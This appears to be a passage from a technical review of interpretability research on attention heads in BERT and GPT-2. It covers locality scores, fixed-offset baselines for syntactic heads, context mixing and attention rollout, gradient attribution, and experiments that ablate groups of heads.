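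Kissane and colleagues found stronger evidence of multiple roles in GPT-2 small. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into many separate features that people can often interpret. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features that the head contributed to most. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate relies on human judgement about which features are related, but even a much lower figure would make it hard to give each head a single label. A head could attend based on grammar from some tokens and position from others, and its locality score would average the two.

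### What a baseline rules out

The fixed-offset baseline controls for position better than anything in the experiments on GPT-2 alignment or sieve bias. Htut and colleagues also tested a version of BERT-large with random weights, but it is a much weaker control. For adjectives, it scored 11.1%, while the best fixed offset scored 78.7%. A head that attends only to a fixed offset would look impressively grammatical next to a random model, because random weights don't make a model favour neighbouring words.

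The baseline also makes it possible to work out how a head does when position is no help. Let $a$ be the head's accuracy and $b$ the accuracy of the best fixed offset. Even if the head is right every time the related word is at the usual offset, its accuracy on the remaining cases must be at least

$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

The table applies this to results from Htut and colleagues. The last column is the minimum accuracy when the related word is not at the usual offset.

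| Relation | Example | Best head (%) | Best fixed offset (%) | Minimum elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preposition and its noun | on, mat | 88.8 | 38.7 | 82 |
| Direct object | cat, fed | 86.4 | 40.5 | 77 |
| Subject | she, fed | 60.7 | 40.4 | 34 |
| Joined by "and" or "or" | cat, dog | 48.9 | 27.8 | 29 |
| Adjective | hungry, cat | 84.0 | 78.7 | 25 |
| Adverbial clause | slept, fed | 26.6 | 10.2 | 18 |
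| Adverb | quickly, ate | 62.6 | 57.6 | 12 |

A head that tracked only position would score zero on cases where the related word isn't at the usual offset. The adjective head has one of the highest accuracies in the table, but that accuracy shows only that it gets at least a quarter of these cases right. For direct objects, the head must get at least 77% right. The minimum is 78% for the direct-object head that Clark and colleagues found in BERT-base.

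Htut and colleagues also found a hint that training can shift heads towards more distant relations. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 26.6% to 34.5% for adverbial clauses and from 48.1% to 63.0% for clauses that act as subjects. Its accuracy for direct objects fell from 86.4% to 83.0%. The test for subject clauses probably had only 27 examples, since every percentage they report for this relation matches a whole number out of 27. If so, the model got four more examples right after fine-tuning.

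### Suppressing syntactic attention in training

A baseline shows that a head's attention follows grammar, but not that the model needs it to. Chen and colleagues tested this in the training experiments from the second section, which penalized or rewarded attention between related words. For each pair of words with a dependency relation, they found the strongest attention between the two words in any head:

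$$\gamma(x_i, x_j) = \max_{h} \alpha^{h}_{ij} + \max_{h} \alpha^{h}_{ji}$$

They then multiplied the total by a constant and added it to the training loss. A positive constant penalizes attention between related words, and a negative one rewards it.

To measure grammatical ability, they used BLiMP, a set of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The model has to give a higher score to a sentence like "These patients do respect themselves" than to the same sentence with "himself". Guessing would give 0.50. These are the averages over three training runs of 100,000 steps:

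| Attention between related words | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

The fall from 0.74 to 0.67 is the best causal evidence that syntactic attention helps BERT-style models learn grammar. The effect is moderate, since the penalized models kept about 70% of their advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the models eventually learned other ways to represent some of what they had lost.

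Natural variation between models doesn't show the same benefit. Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation across all 25 MultiBERTs between how well a model's heads matched grammatical relations and its accuracy on BLiMP. The models may have been too similar for a correlation to show up. Still, the result means that a better score for syntactic heads doesn't indicate that a model has better grammar.

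The penalty can fall directly on local attention because $\gamma$ uses the strongest attention in any head, so a single previous-token head would incur nearly the full penalty for one direction of every relation between neighbours. One way to lower the penalty is to weaken the offset heads. Chen and colleagues report a change of this kind. In the penalized models, relative position predicted attention less well, and the nearest words no longer received most of it. They think these models relied more on the meaning of distant words.

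The models' grammar may have suffered because they lost syntactic attention or because they lost local attention. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an intervention can affect some related factor, but they argue that their penalty targets syntax closely enough for the effect to come from syntactic attention or something strongly associated with it. Nearness is strongly associated with syntax, so the effect could still come from losing local attention. A useful control would be to penalize attention between words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated. If accuracy on BLiMP fell just as far, local attention would be the better explanation.

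### When the related word is far away

Long relations are the most informative cases, because position and grammar then predict different attention patterns. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) found two BERT heads that connect adjectives with their nouns at different distances. Head 9 in layer 3 does so when the words are at most two positions apart, and head 10 in layer 7 when they are further apart, as "stable" and "economy" are in "a stable, green economy". A locality score would separate these two heads, although they follow the same relation, and would group head 9 in layer 3 with previous-token heads that follow no relation.

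*Beyond Sequence Order* (2026) tried to strengthen attention between distant but related words by adding grammatical information to a model's position vectors. One experiment with ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, examined test sentences that the modified model judged correctly and the original did not. Attention from the verb to its object was higher in the modified model in 17 of 20 cases. This fits the idea that syntactic attention helps when position doesn't show which words are related. But the sample is small, the figures average over all heads, and the paper chose only sentences on which the modified model did better.

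Attention may also matter more for some kinds of grammar than for others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) searched language models for the units that respond most to grammatical errors. For agreement, such as between a subject and its verb, these were mostly in the feed-forward parts of the model, which process each token separately. For relations that often span longer distances, such as between "themselves" and the noun it refers to, they were mostly in the attention layers. The paper suggests that attention is more involved in long-distance relations. Agreement needs attention too, because a feed-forward unit can't compare a verb with its subject until attention has brought information about one to the other. Still, the result is a reason to look for syntactic heads among those that attend to more distant tokens as well as among the most local ones.

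For a head that scores as both local and syntactic, the most direct test is to exclude every word pair at its usual offset and measure its accuracy on the rest. Clearly, BERT's direct-object heads would pass this test and head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small would fail it. Most of the heads that *The heads hypothesis* labels as both could pass or fail.

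## Attending to nearby positions and drawing on nearby words

When a head in layer 10 attends from "cat" to the position of "the", it receives information from a vector that combines the word "the" with what each of the nine earlier layers has added from other positions. A head can therefore attend only to the neighbouring token and still collect information from the whole text. Locality scores and fixed-offset baselines use only positions, so neither can detect this.

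### How each position comes to hold several words

Suppose a model has two layers with one head each, and both heads have the toy head's attention map for "she fed the cat". Suppose also each layer makes a position's new vector from equal parts of its old vector and the head's output. After the first layer, the vector at "the" is 54% "the" and 41% "fed". The table shows the result when the second head attends from "cat".

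| | she | fed | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to each position | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Share from each original word | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The head still attends mostly to the previous position, but more than a third of its information comes from the verb. The head's mean distance from "cat" is 1.08 tokens when measured by attention and 1.48 when measured by original word.

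The gap between how far away a head attends and how far away the words it draws on are grows with depth. If every layer of a 12-layer model had only a perfect previous-token head, the head in layer 12 would have a mean attention distance of 1. The original words behind its output would be 6.5 tokens away on average, because each of the 11 lower layers would move half of the content along by one token. A single broad head in a lower layer could also spread a little of every word to every position.

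Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-base with gradients. If $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ early in the model and $z_i$ is the vector at position $i$ somewhere later, the contribution of $x_j$ to $z_i$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial z_i / \partial x_j \right\rVert}{\sum_{k} \left\lVert \partial z_i / \partial x_k \right\rVert}$$

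The derivative is a table of how much each number in $z_i$ changes when each number in $x_j$ changes slightly, and the double bars denote the overall size of that table. Dividing by the total makes the contributions to each $z_i$ sum to 1. Brunner and colleagues call this method Hidden Token Attribution.

They applied it to 408 sentence pairs of 26 to 92 tokens. After the first layer, a token's own input contributed a median of 30.6% to the vector at its position. The median fell to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. In the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

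A small share can still be enough to identify a word. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to turn last-layer vectors back into input vectors, then picked the closest match among the tokens of the same input. This recovered the right token 93% of the time. Choosing among those tokens is easier than choosing from BERT's whole vocabulary, but the result means that the last-layer vector at the position of "cat" usually still contains enough information to tell "cat" from the other tokens in the input.

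The context mixed into each token's representation also comes mostly from nearby tokens. At the first, middle and last layers, the closest neighbours contributed the most on average, although tokens more than ten places away contributed more in deep layers than in early ones. A deep head that attends to neighbouring tokens therefore probably draws more on nearby words than on distant ones, but much less exclusively than its attention map suggests.

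Researchers disagree about how much mixing there is. In the analysis that included each token's existing vector, Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that other tokens supply, on average, only about 19% of an attention block's output in BERT-base. They measured vector lengths, whereas Brunner and colleagues measured sensitivity to small changes, so the figures needn't match. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that the 19% treats a token's existing vector as its own content, when earlier layers have already mixed context into it. Even at 19% per layer, only about 8% of a token's original content would remain after 12 layers if none of it returned from other tokens.

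### Tracing attention back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input using only attention weights. The first, attention rollout, is the method behind the toy example. If $A^l$ is the attention map of layer $l$, averaged over its heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which links each position to itself, then

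$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5\,A^l + 0.5\,I \qquad\qquad R^l = \hat{A}^l\, \hat{A}^{l-1} \cdots \hat{A}^1$$

Multiplying the matrices sums the weights of all paths from a word to a position in a higher layer, where each path's weight is the product of its link weights. To study one head, a researcher can multiply its attention map by the rollout of the layers below.

The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from a word to a later position. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest link. In the toy example, the path from "fed" through "the" to "cat" has links of 0.41 and 0.76. Rollout multiplies them to get 0.31, while flow takes the smaller one, 0.41.

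Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the attention from the model's [CLS] token, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

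| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | -0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

In the first layer, where each position still holds one word, plain attention is the best guide to which words matter. By layer 3 it is useless for this, while the traced versions do well, as we would expect if mixing were the problem.

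The results for larger models are much less encouraging. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 100 movie-review sentences. The last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, removed the words each method ranked most important and measured how far the probability of the model's prediction fell. For BERT on movie-review sentences, it fell by an average of 0.07 with rollout, about 0.20 to 0.22 with gradient methods, and 0.32 with ALTI, their own method. ALTI keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights with estimates of what each token contributes to the attention block's output. Rollout came last on this measure in all six combinations of model and dataset.

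Rollout's fixed split between old vector and attention is probably one reason. The split implies that nearly half of each block's output comes from other tokens, compared with the 19% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured. Rollout also leaves out value vectors and the feed-forward parts of each layer. Researchers still use it, but *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention links positions rather than an exact account of how the vectors change.

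### Attribution for single heads

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2021) used gradient attribution to measure how the output of each BERT head depends on the input tokens. They calculated the contributions to a head's output, $z_i$, from the vectors that enter the head from the layer below and, separately, from the original word vectors at the bottom of the model.

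They used BERT-base without fine-tuning and 1,800 sentence pairs from MNLI, each 6 to 64 tokens long. For every token and head, they correlated the attention weights with the contributions, then averaged the correlations over tokens to get one figure per head.

| Attribution to | Pearson correlation with attention | Rank correlation with attention |
|---|---|---|
| The head's own inputs | Above 0.85 for 90% of heads | Above 0.95 for 75% of heads |
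| The original words | Below 0.5 for most heads after four layers; median below 0.25 in the last four | Median below 0.7 by layer 3 and below 0.25 in the last layer |

Pascual and colleagues call the first kind of pattern "local" and the second "global". "Local" refers to what happens inside the head and "global" to the head's relation to the model's input, whatever the distance between tokens. A head that attends 50 tokens away therefore has a local pattern, and a head that draws only on the original previous word has a global one. An earlier paper by Brunner and colleagues, which all three researchers co-wrote, uses "local" in the ordinary sense of nearby context.

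Pascual and colleagues see the high correlations in the first row as evidence that the attribution method works. The algebra makes a close match likely from the start. Since a head's output is $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, and the same matrix $W^V$ produces every value vector,

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_j} = \alpha_{ij}\,W^V + \text{the effect of } x_j \text{ on the attention weights}$$

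If the second term were zero, the size of $W^V$ would cancel and the contribution would equal the attention weight. The result therefore shows that the second term is usually small. It isn't evidence that attention weights measure how much information a head moves, because the first term doesn't include the lengths of the value vectors.

The low correlations in the second row are more informative, since the formula doesn't require them. They mean that a deep head's attention map is a poor guide to which words contribute to its output. But they don't show whether those words are nearer or further than the attended positions. To find out, Pascual and colleagues plotted both attention and contributions against relative position.

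### From earlier tokens to later ones

In the first layers, heads attend more to earlier tokens than to later ones. Three heads in layer 2 place almost no attention on later tokens. The balance soon reverses, and in deep layers most heads attend more to later tokens. German and Arabic versions of BERT show the same trend.

Contributions from the original words are split much more evenly between the two sides of a position than attention is, especially after layer 4. Pascual and colleagues explain that early layers mix context from preceding words into each position. When deeper heads attend to later positions, they also pick up that earlier context, which balances the total. A deep head can therefore attend mostly to one side but draw about equally on words from both.

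They also suggest that BERT handles language from left to right, as people do. Special tokens could explain much of the shift more simply. Early heads often favour [CLS], which comes before every other token, and heads in layers 6 to 10 favour [SEP]. In a sentence pair, both separators come after the tokens of the first sentence, and only one comes after those of the second. If heads split their attention to [SEP] evenly between the two separators, and the sentences were equally long, about three-quarters of it would go to later positions. German and Arabic BERT use the same kind of special tokens, so they would show the same trend.

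Pascual and colleagues do not report a version without special tokens. The strongest offset heads don't follow the trend. All five next-token heads that Clark and colleagues found are in the first six layers, but two of the four previous-token heads are in layers 7 and 8.

### Diagonals, blocks and separators

Pascual and colleagues also compared attention and attribution maps for individual sentence pairs, using five pattern types from earlier research. Offset heads produce a diagonal line in attention maps, but this line mostly fades in the attribution maps, where the heads appear to draw on much of the text. Words near the diagonal still tend to contribute the most, which agrees with the finding that mixed-in context comes mainly from nearby words.

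Block patterns, in which tokens attend within their own sentence and the attention map contains two squares, last longer. The same squares appear in the attribution maps of early layers, but Pascual and colleagues found none beyond layer 4. If the lower layers had already mixed the two sentences, attention within one sentence would also bring in words from the other, and the squares would blur. Pascual and colleagues conclude that BERT first gathers context within each sentence and later combines the two. These comparisons rely on looking at randomly chosen examples, so they don't establish how many heads behave this way.

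Some heads put most of their attention on [SEP] and [CLS], which produces vertical stripes in the attention map, but their attribution maps spread across the text. Pascual and colleagues infer that [SEP] stores general context, which other heads then collect. On this interpretation, a head that attends only to [SEP] retrieves that context, whereas under the no-op hypothesis it does nothing.

The attribution maps support the first half of that claim better than the second. They indicate that the vector at [SEP] depends on many words, which is likely for any position in a deep layer. But the contributions to a head's output always sum to 1, even if the output is tiny, so a head that gets almost nothing from [SEP] would have the same map as one that gets a useful summary. Kobayashi and colleagues found short value vectors at [SEP], which suggests that heads often get little from it. [SEP] may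 well hold context that most heads hardly use. Removing its value vector from one head at a time would test the second half of the claim better.

### How far to trust the gradients

Like the gradients that Clark and colleagues calculated for [SEP], these measure only the effects of very small changes, and removing a word can have a different effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example that amounts to the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Reducing the input to zero lowers the output by 0.993, nearly all of it, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034 because the curve is almost flat there. A word that has already had its full effect on a head could look unimportant in the same way.

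Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the method also ignores the size of the input vector. Multiplying the gradient by the input would account for size, but *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proves that the resulting scores do not keep the same total when they pass through a layer's normalization step.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested gradient methods on sentences where one word determines the answer, such as "pictures" in "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne". These methods gave that word the most credit in early layers, but a probe could read the correct number (singular or plural) from the masked position more easily in later layers. Across layers, the correlation between the word's credit and the probe's performance was between -0.86 and -0.97 for three gradient methods in pre-trained BERT. The paper's own method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vectors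 to zero and measures how much the layer's output changes. Its correlation was 0.65.

That is a serious problem for using gradients to compare layers, but it applies only partly to Pascual and colleagues' work. The three methods measured how the model's final answer depends on each layer's vectors. Pascual and colleagues measured how a head's output depends on the words below it, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* doesn't test that use of gradients.

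Gradient attributions also appear to be less repeatable than ALTI. When Ferrando and colleagues fine-tuned ten of the MultiBERTs, ALTI's rankings of important words agreed more closely across the models than the rankings from gradient methods did. A low correlation between attention and attribution could therefore come partly from noise in the attribution. Still, noise alone wouldn't easily explain why the correlation is high for a head's own inputs and falls steadily with depth.

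### When different weights give the same output

Pascual and colleagues limited their texts to 64 tokens because attention weights can be ambiguous in longer ones. BERT-base's value vectors have only 64 numbers each, so with many more than 64 tokens, several sets of weights can produce exactly the same average.

The toy head has the same problem because its four value vectors have only two numbers each. For "cat", the value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 1) gave an output of (0.90, 1.72). All three rows below produce that output.

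| Weights | she | fed | the | cat | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.08 |
| Alternative | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.28 |
| Alternative | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

The rest of the model receives only the output, so it would behave identically in all three cases, even though the locality score changes. Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can generally produce the same output in BERT-base when a text has more than 65 tokens, even if the weights must be positive and sum to 1. For a text of 128 tokens, the maximum that Clark and colleagues used, the weights could change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the output.

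Brunner and colleagues therefore proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. With effective attention, the peak of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared on the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues, which fits the no-op hypothesis. Effective attention would be awkward to use in a locality score, though, because its weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1.

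Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, replied that the proof does not account for how a head produces its weights. Queries and keys also have only 64 numbers each, which limits the attention maps that a head can produce. They trained a one-layer model on movie reviews, took a sample of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens, and constructed 1,000 alternative maps for each. The head could not have produced any of these alternatives. They concluded that attention weights are closer to unique than the proof implies, but still not guaranteed to be unique.

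Their objection is good if the question is whether the head could have attended differently. It matters less for interpreting a locality score, because part of a head's actual attention can still have no effect on its output. This ambiguity can't explain the mismatch Pascual and colleagues found, since all their texts were short enough to avoid it.

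## Sorting heads by pattern and distance, and removing each group

Attention maps and attributions help show what information reaches a head, but not what the model would lose without it. Two studies of BERT tested this by sorting heads into types and switching some of them off.

### Five patterns in BERT-base

Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on seven language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. They sorted attention maps by how they look and found five recurring patterns.

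| Pattern | Where the attention goes |
|---|---|
| Vertical | Mostly [CLS] and [SEP], which produces stripes |
| Diagonal | The previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal | A mixture of the two patterns above |
| Block | Tokens in the same sentence |
| Heterogeneous | Depends on the input, with no fixed structure |

They labelled about 400 maps by hand, 30% of them as vertical, and trained an image classifier on them. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 on the labelled maps. F1 combines how often the assigned labels are right with the share of each type's maps that the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. They then ran the classifier on up to 1,000 examples from each task.

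The heterogeneous share ranged from 32% to 61%, depending on the task. The lowest and highest shares both came from paraphrase tasks, using models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained BERT, so the share depends on the texts and the fine-tuning as well as on BERT itself. In a summary that TOPBOTS republished, Kovaleva and colleagues add that at least a third of heads simply attend to [SEP] and [CLS].

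*The heads hypothesis* reports that 73% of heads attend to special tokens, but it uses a looser rule. In a 60-token input with three special tokens, a head counts if it puts only 15% of its attention on them. A head can also have other roles under this rule, whereas the classifier gives each map a single label.

Kovaleva and colleagues treat the heterogeneous share as an upper bound on the heads that might capture meaningful structure beyond adjacency and separators. That bound seems unreliable. Head 8-10, which finds direct objects, attends from most other words to [SEP], so its map may well look vertical. Other grammatical heads may look diagonal, because related words are often neighbours. Kovaleva and colleagues' own candidate heads for linking verbs with subjects also had diagonal maps, and they could not separate grammar from attention to adjacent tokens.

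### Switching off one head at a time

To disable a head, Kovaleva and colleagues gave every token the same attention weight, $1/L$, where $L$ is the input's length. The head still passes on information, but it can no longer attend to some tokens more than others.

Disabling many of the heads made no difference, and on every task, disabling some heads improved performance. The largest gain from disabling one head ranged from 0.1 points on a sentence-similarity task to 1.2 points on MRPC, a paraphrase task. Disabling the entire first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a task of judging whether one text follows from another.

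The RTE validation set has 277 examples, so a gain of 3.2 points is nine more correct answers, and the 1.2-point gain on MRPC is five more out of 408. These are also the best results from testing 144 heads or 12 layers, and removing some of those would appear to help by chance. The evidence that BERT performs about as well without most single heads is much stronger than the evidence that it performs better without them.

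Kovaleva and colleagues tested whether BERT's accuracy depends on the heads that follow a particular semantic relation. They took 473 short sentences in which annotators had linked a word to a participant in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". They excluded pairs less than two tokens apart, so that attention to neighbours could not explain the results. Two of BERT's 144 heads gave these links unusually high weights, but disabling either one did not reduce accuracy on any task.

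Two other heads did seem to matter for both RTE and the sentence-similarity task. They attend to words that appear in both sentences, which probably helps the model compare the sentences. A locality score would reveal little about this role, as with the induction heads in GPT-2 small.

A head can also look dispensable because another head does the same job. In the TOPBOTS summary, Kovaleva and colleagues acknowledge that some important heads in BERT may have such duplicates, and that finding them would require disabling heads in every combination. With 144 heads, there are more than $10^{43}$ combinations. Removing all heads of one type at once is a practical alternative because it should remove many of the duplicates too.

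### Twenty-one numbers per head

Guan and colleagues did this with BERT-large, which has 384 heads. Their model was fine-tuned on SQuAD, a task in which the model marks the words in a passage that answer a question. They sorted the heads automatically, using distance.

They described each head with 21 numbers. Four are its attention to [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops, and one is each token's attention to itself. The other 16 divide the remaining attention by distance. In an input of $L$ tokens, window $i$, counting from 0 to 15, is

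$$F(i) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{s=1}^{L}\ \sum_{t = iL/16}^{(i+1)L/16} \alpha_{s,\,s \pm t}$$

The inner sum adds the attention from token $s$ to tokens on either side whose distance from $s$ falls in the window, and the outer sum averages this over all tokens. Guan and colleagues then averaged the 21 numbers over 1,000 SQuAD examples.

These windows are coarse and ignore direction. With 160 tokens, each is 10 tokens wide, so a previous-token head looks the same as a head that always attends eight tokens back. More pairs of tokens are also close together than far apart, so if there were no special tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would put about 12% of it in the nearest window and 0.4% in the farthest.

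Guan and colleagues grouped the heads with K-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. They chose four groups:

| Group | Share of heads | Number of heads | Main layers | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 26.04% | 100 | Early | Broad, with little on special tokens |
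| Diagonal | 25.56% | 102 | Nearly all | Mostly nearby, with some on special tokens |
| Dense-and-vertical | 34.11% | 131 | Middle | Broad, with a lot on special tokens |
| Vertical | 13.28% | 51 | Late | Mostly on special tokens |

The head counts can be calculated from the published percentages, except for the diagonal group. Its published share, 25.56%, is not a whole number of heads out of 384, and the four shares add up to only 98.99%. The other three groups leave 102 heads, or 26.56%, so 25.56% is probably a misprint.

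Guan and colleagues say their groups match the patterns Kovaleva and colleagues found, but the heterogeneous pattern has no counterpart among those groups. Averaging over 1,000 examples is a likely reason. If a head attends to different places in different texts, its average is a smooth spread over many distances, so it could end up in one of the broad groups. The heads most likely to respond to the words would then be mixed with heads that have no preference among words.

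The groups were about 96% stable on random halves of the data, but this figure is hard to interpret because Guan and colleagues do not make clear whether they halved the texts or the heads. Only halving the texts would test whether a head's distance profile repeats. Three or five groups were also stable, but the researchers could not interpret them, so they chose four.

Automatic sorting also depends on how a researcher represents the maps. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) grouped maps from newer models with a neural network that learned its own features, and found similar motifs in different clusters. The paper suggests treating a map as a combination of smaller patterns.

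### Removing one group at a time

Guan and colleagues then removed each group by setting all its attention weights to zero, so that its heads produced no output. They did not retrain the model. In a second test, they instead used uniform weights of $1/L$, as Kovaleva and colleagues had done. The table gives the percentage of SQuAD questions answered correctly. The intact model scored 82.85%.

| Heads changed | Number of heads | Accuracy with zero weights | Accuracy with uniform weights |
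|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 | 79.92 | 74.68 |
| Diagonal | 102 | 4.59 | 1.27 |
| Dense-and-vertical | 131 | 73.33 | 9.13 |
| Vertical | 51 | 81.42 | 53.17 |

The model answers almost nothing correctly when its diagonal heads are removed, but loses only 2.93 points when its dense heads are removed. The two groups are almost the same size, so the number of heads doesn't explain the gap. This is the best evidence so far that a distance profile can give some indication of how much a model depends on a set of heads.

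Removing the whole group doesn't show which of the diagonal heads matter, or why. The windows are so wide that the group probably includes both offset heads and grammatical heads. A head that finds direct objects two or three words away would have a similar profile to a head that always attends two tokens back. The collapse could therefore come from losing the offset heads, the grammatical heads or both.

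Removing the vertical group, which is the smallest, lowers performance by only 1.43 points, and Guan and colleagues call the group insignificant. Per head, though, the drop is about the same as for the dense group, roughly 0.03 points. It is 0.07 points for dense-and-vertical heads and 0.77 for diagonal heads.

Guan and colleagues also removed two groups at once, and those results make the vertical heads look more important:

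| Groups removed | Sum of the separate losses | Actual loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense and vertical | 4.4 | 7.5 | 75.31 |
| Dense-and-vertical and vertical | 11.0 | 26.0 | 56.87 |

Removing the vertical heads after the dense-and-vertical heads lowers performance by another 16.5 points, more than ten times the drop from removing only the vertical heads. The two groups presumably have some functions in common, so the duplication problem applies to whole groups as well as single heads. A small loss may mean only that other heads can perform the same functions.

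### Why uniform attention does more damage than none

In every group, making the heads' attention uniform hurt the model more than removing the heads. This is odd if the purpose is to measure how much the model needs those heads, because a head with uniform attention still supplies some information.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information that the component supplied. Spoofing happens when the replacement value misleads the rest of the model, either by making one input look like another or by creating a combination that never occurred in training.

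To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{difference between } M(x) \text{ and } M_a(x)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $x$, and $M_a(x)$ is its prediction when the component's output is always $a$. The test used GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing it, so most of the apparent importance in the zeroing test was spoofing.

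Zeroing may exaggerate BERT's dependence on its diagonal heads in the same way. The later parts of the model normally receive output from those 102 heads, and an output of zero may be very unusual. But zero is probably close to the normal output of vertical heads, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separators these heads attend to usually contribute little.

Replacing a vertical head's attention with uniform attention would greatly change its output. If a head puts 90% of its attention on separators that contribute nothing and spreads the other 10% evenly over the words, uniform attention would make its output about ten times as large. A dense head already spreads its attention widely, so the same replacement would change its output much less.

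This explanation fits the results. Uniform attention lowers the score by about 0.08 points per dense head, but by 0.56 per dense-and-vertical head and 0.58 per vertical head. These averages are rough because losses don't simply add up across heads. Still, the loss per head is about the same for the two groups that put a lot of attention on special tokens, although Guan and colleagues call one crucial and the other insignificant.

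Guan and colleagues conclude that the exact weights are trivial in dense heads but not in dense-and-vertical heads. The contrast between 74.68% and 9.13% is large enough to support a real difference between the groups. Heads in both groups attend to distant words, so a score that measured only the distance to ordinary words would tend to group them together.

Excluding separators and rescaling the remaining attention can give two different heads the same mean distance. A dense head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens and a head that puts half its attention on separators and spreads the rest evenly would both have a mean distance of about 43 tokens. The share of attention on special tokens would distinguish them, which is another reason to report it alongside the distance.

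But accuracy was still 73.33% when the dense-and-vertical heads produced no output, so the 9.13% doesn't show that the model needs them to choose particular words. The model may mainly need these heads to produce little output when they have nothing useful to add. A test could leave each head's attention to special tokens unchanged and make only its attention to ordinary words uniform. If accuracy barely fell, the choice of words would not matter much.

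Researchers who study newer models have not settled on what should replace a removed head's output. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) says that using the head's average output lowers the risk of unnatural values. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that the average keeps the constant part of the output and removes only the part that varies with the input. In its preliminary tests, averages often failed to distinguish groups of heads, so it used zeros. Guan and colleagues did not test average outputs.

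### Attention within and between sentences

Guan and colleagues also removed only part of a group's attention, either to tokens in the same sentence or to tokens in other sentences. In half of these tests they changed one group, and in the other half they changed every group except one to find out how much the unchanged group could do alone.

| Attention removed | Heads changed | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
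| Within sentences | Diagonal | 16.96 |
| Between sentences | Diagonal | 82.29 |
| Within sentences | Dense-and-vertical | 80.28 |
| Between sentences | Dense-and-vertical | 77.95 |
| Within sentences | All except diagonal | 71.80 |
| Between sentences | All except diagonal | 10.11 |
| Within sentences | All except dense-and-vertical | 14.83 |
| Between sentences | All except dense-and-vertical | 75.54 |

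(The paper's text gives the first result as 19.96%, but its table has 16.96%.)

Accuracy drops sharply when diagonal heads can't attend within sentences, but hardly changes when they can't attend between sentences. When they are the only heads that can attend within sentences, the model still reaches 71.80% accuracy. So diagonal heads are necessary and nearly sufficient for handling information within a sentence, at least in this task.

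The dense, vertical, and dense-and-vertical heads seem to share the role of carrying information between sentences, and can compensate for one another. Guan and colleagues conclude instead that BERT gets long-distance information mostly through the dense-and-vertical heads. When only those heads can attend between sentences, accuracy is 75.54%, so they can carry most of this information alone. But when every group except them can, accuracy is slightly higher, at 77.95%. The diagonal heads contribute almost nothing between sentences, so the dense and vertical heads must also be able to carry most of the information.

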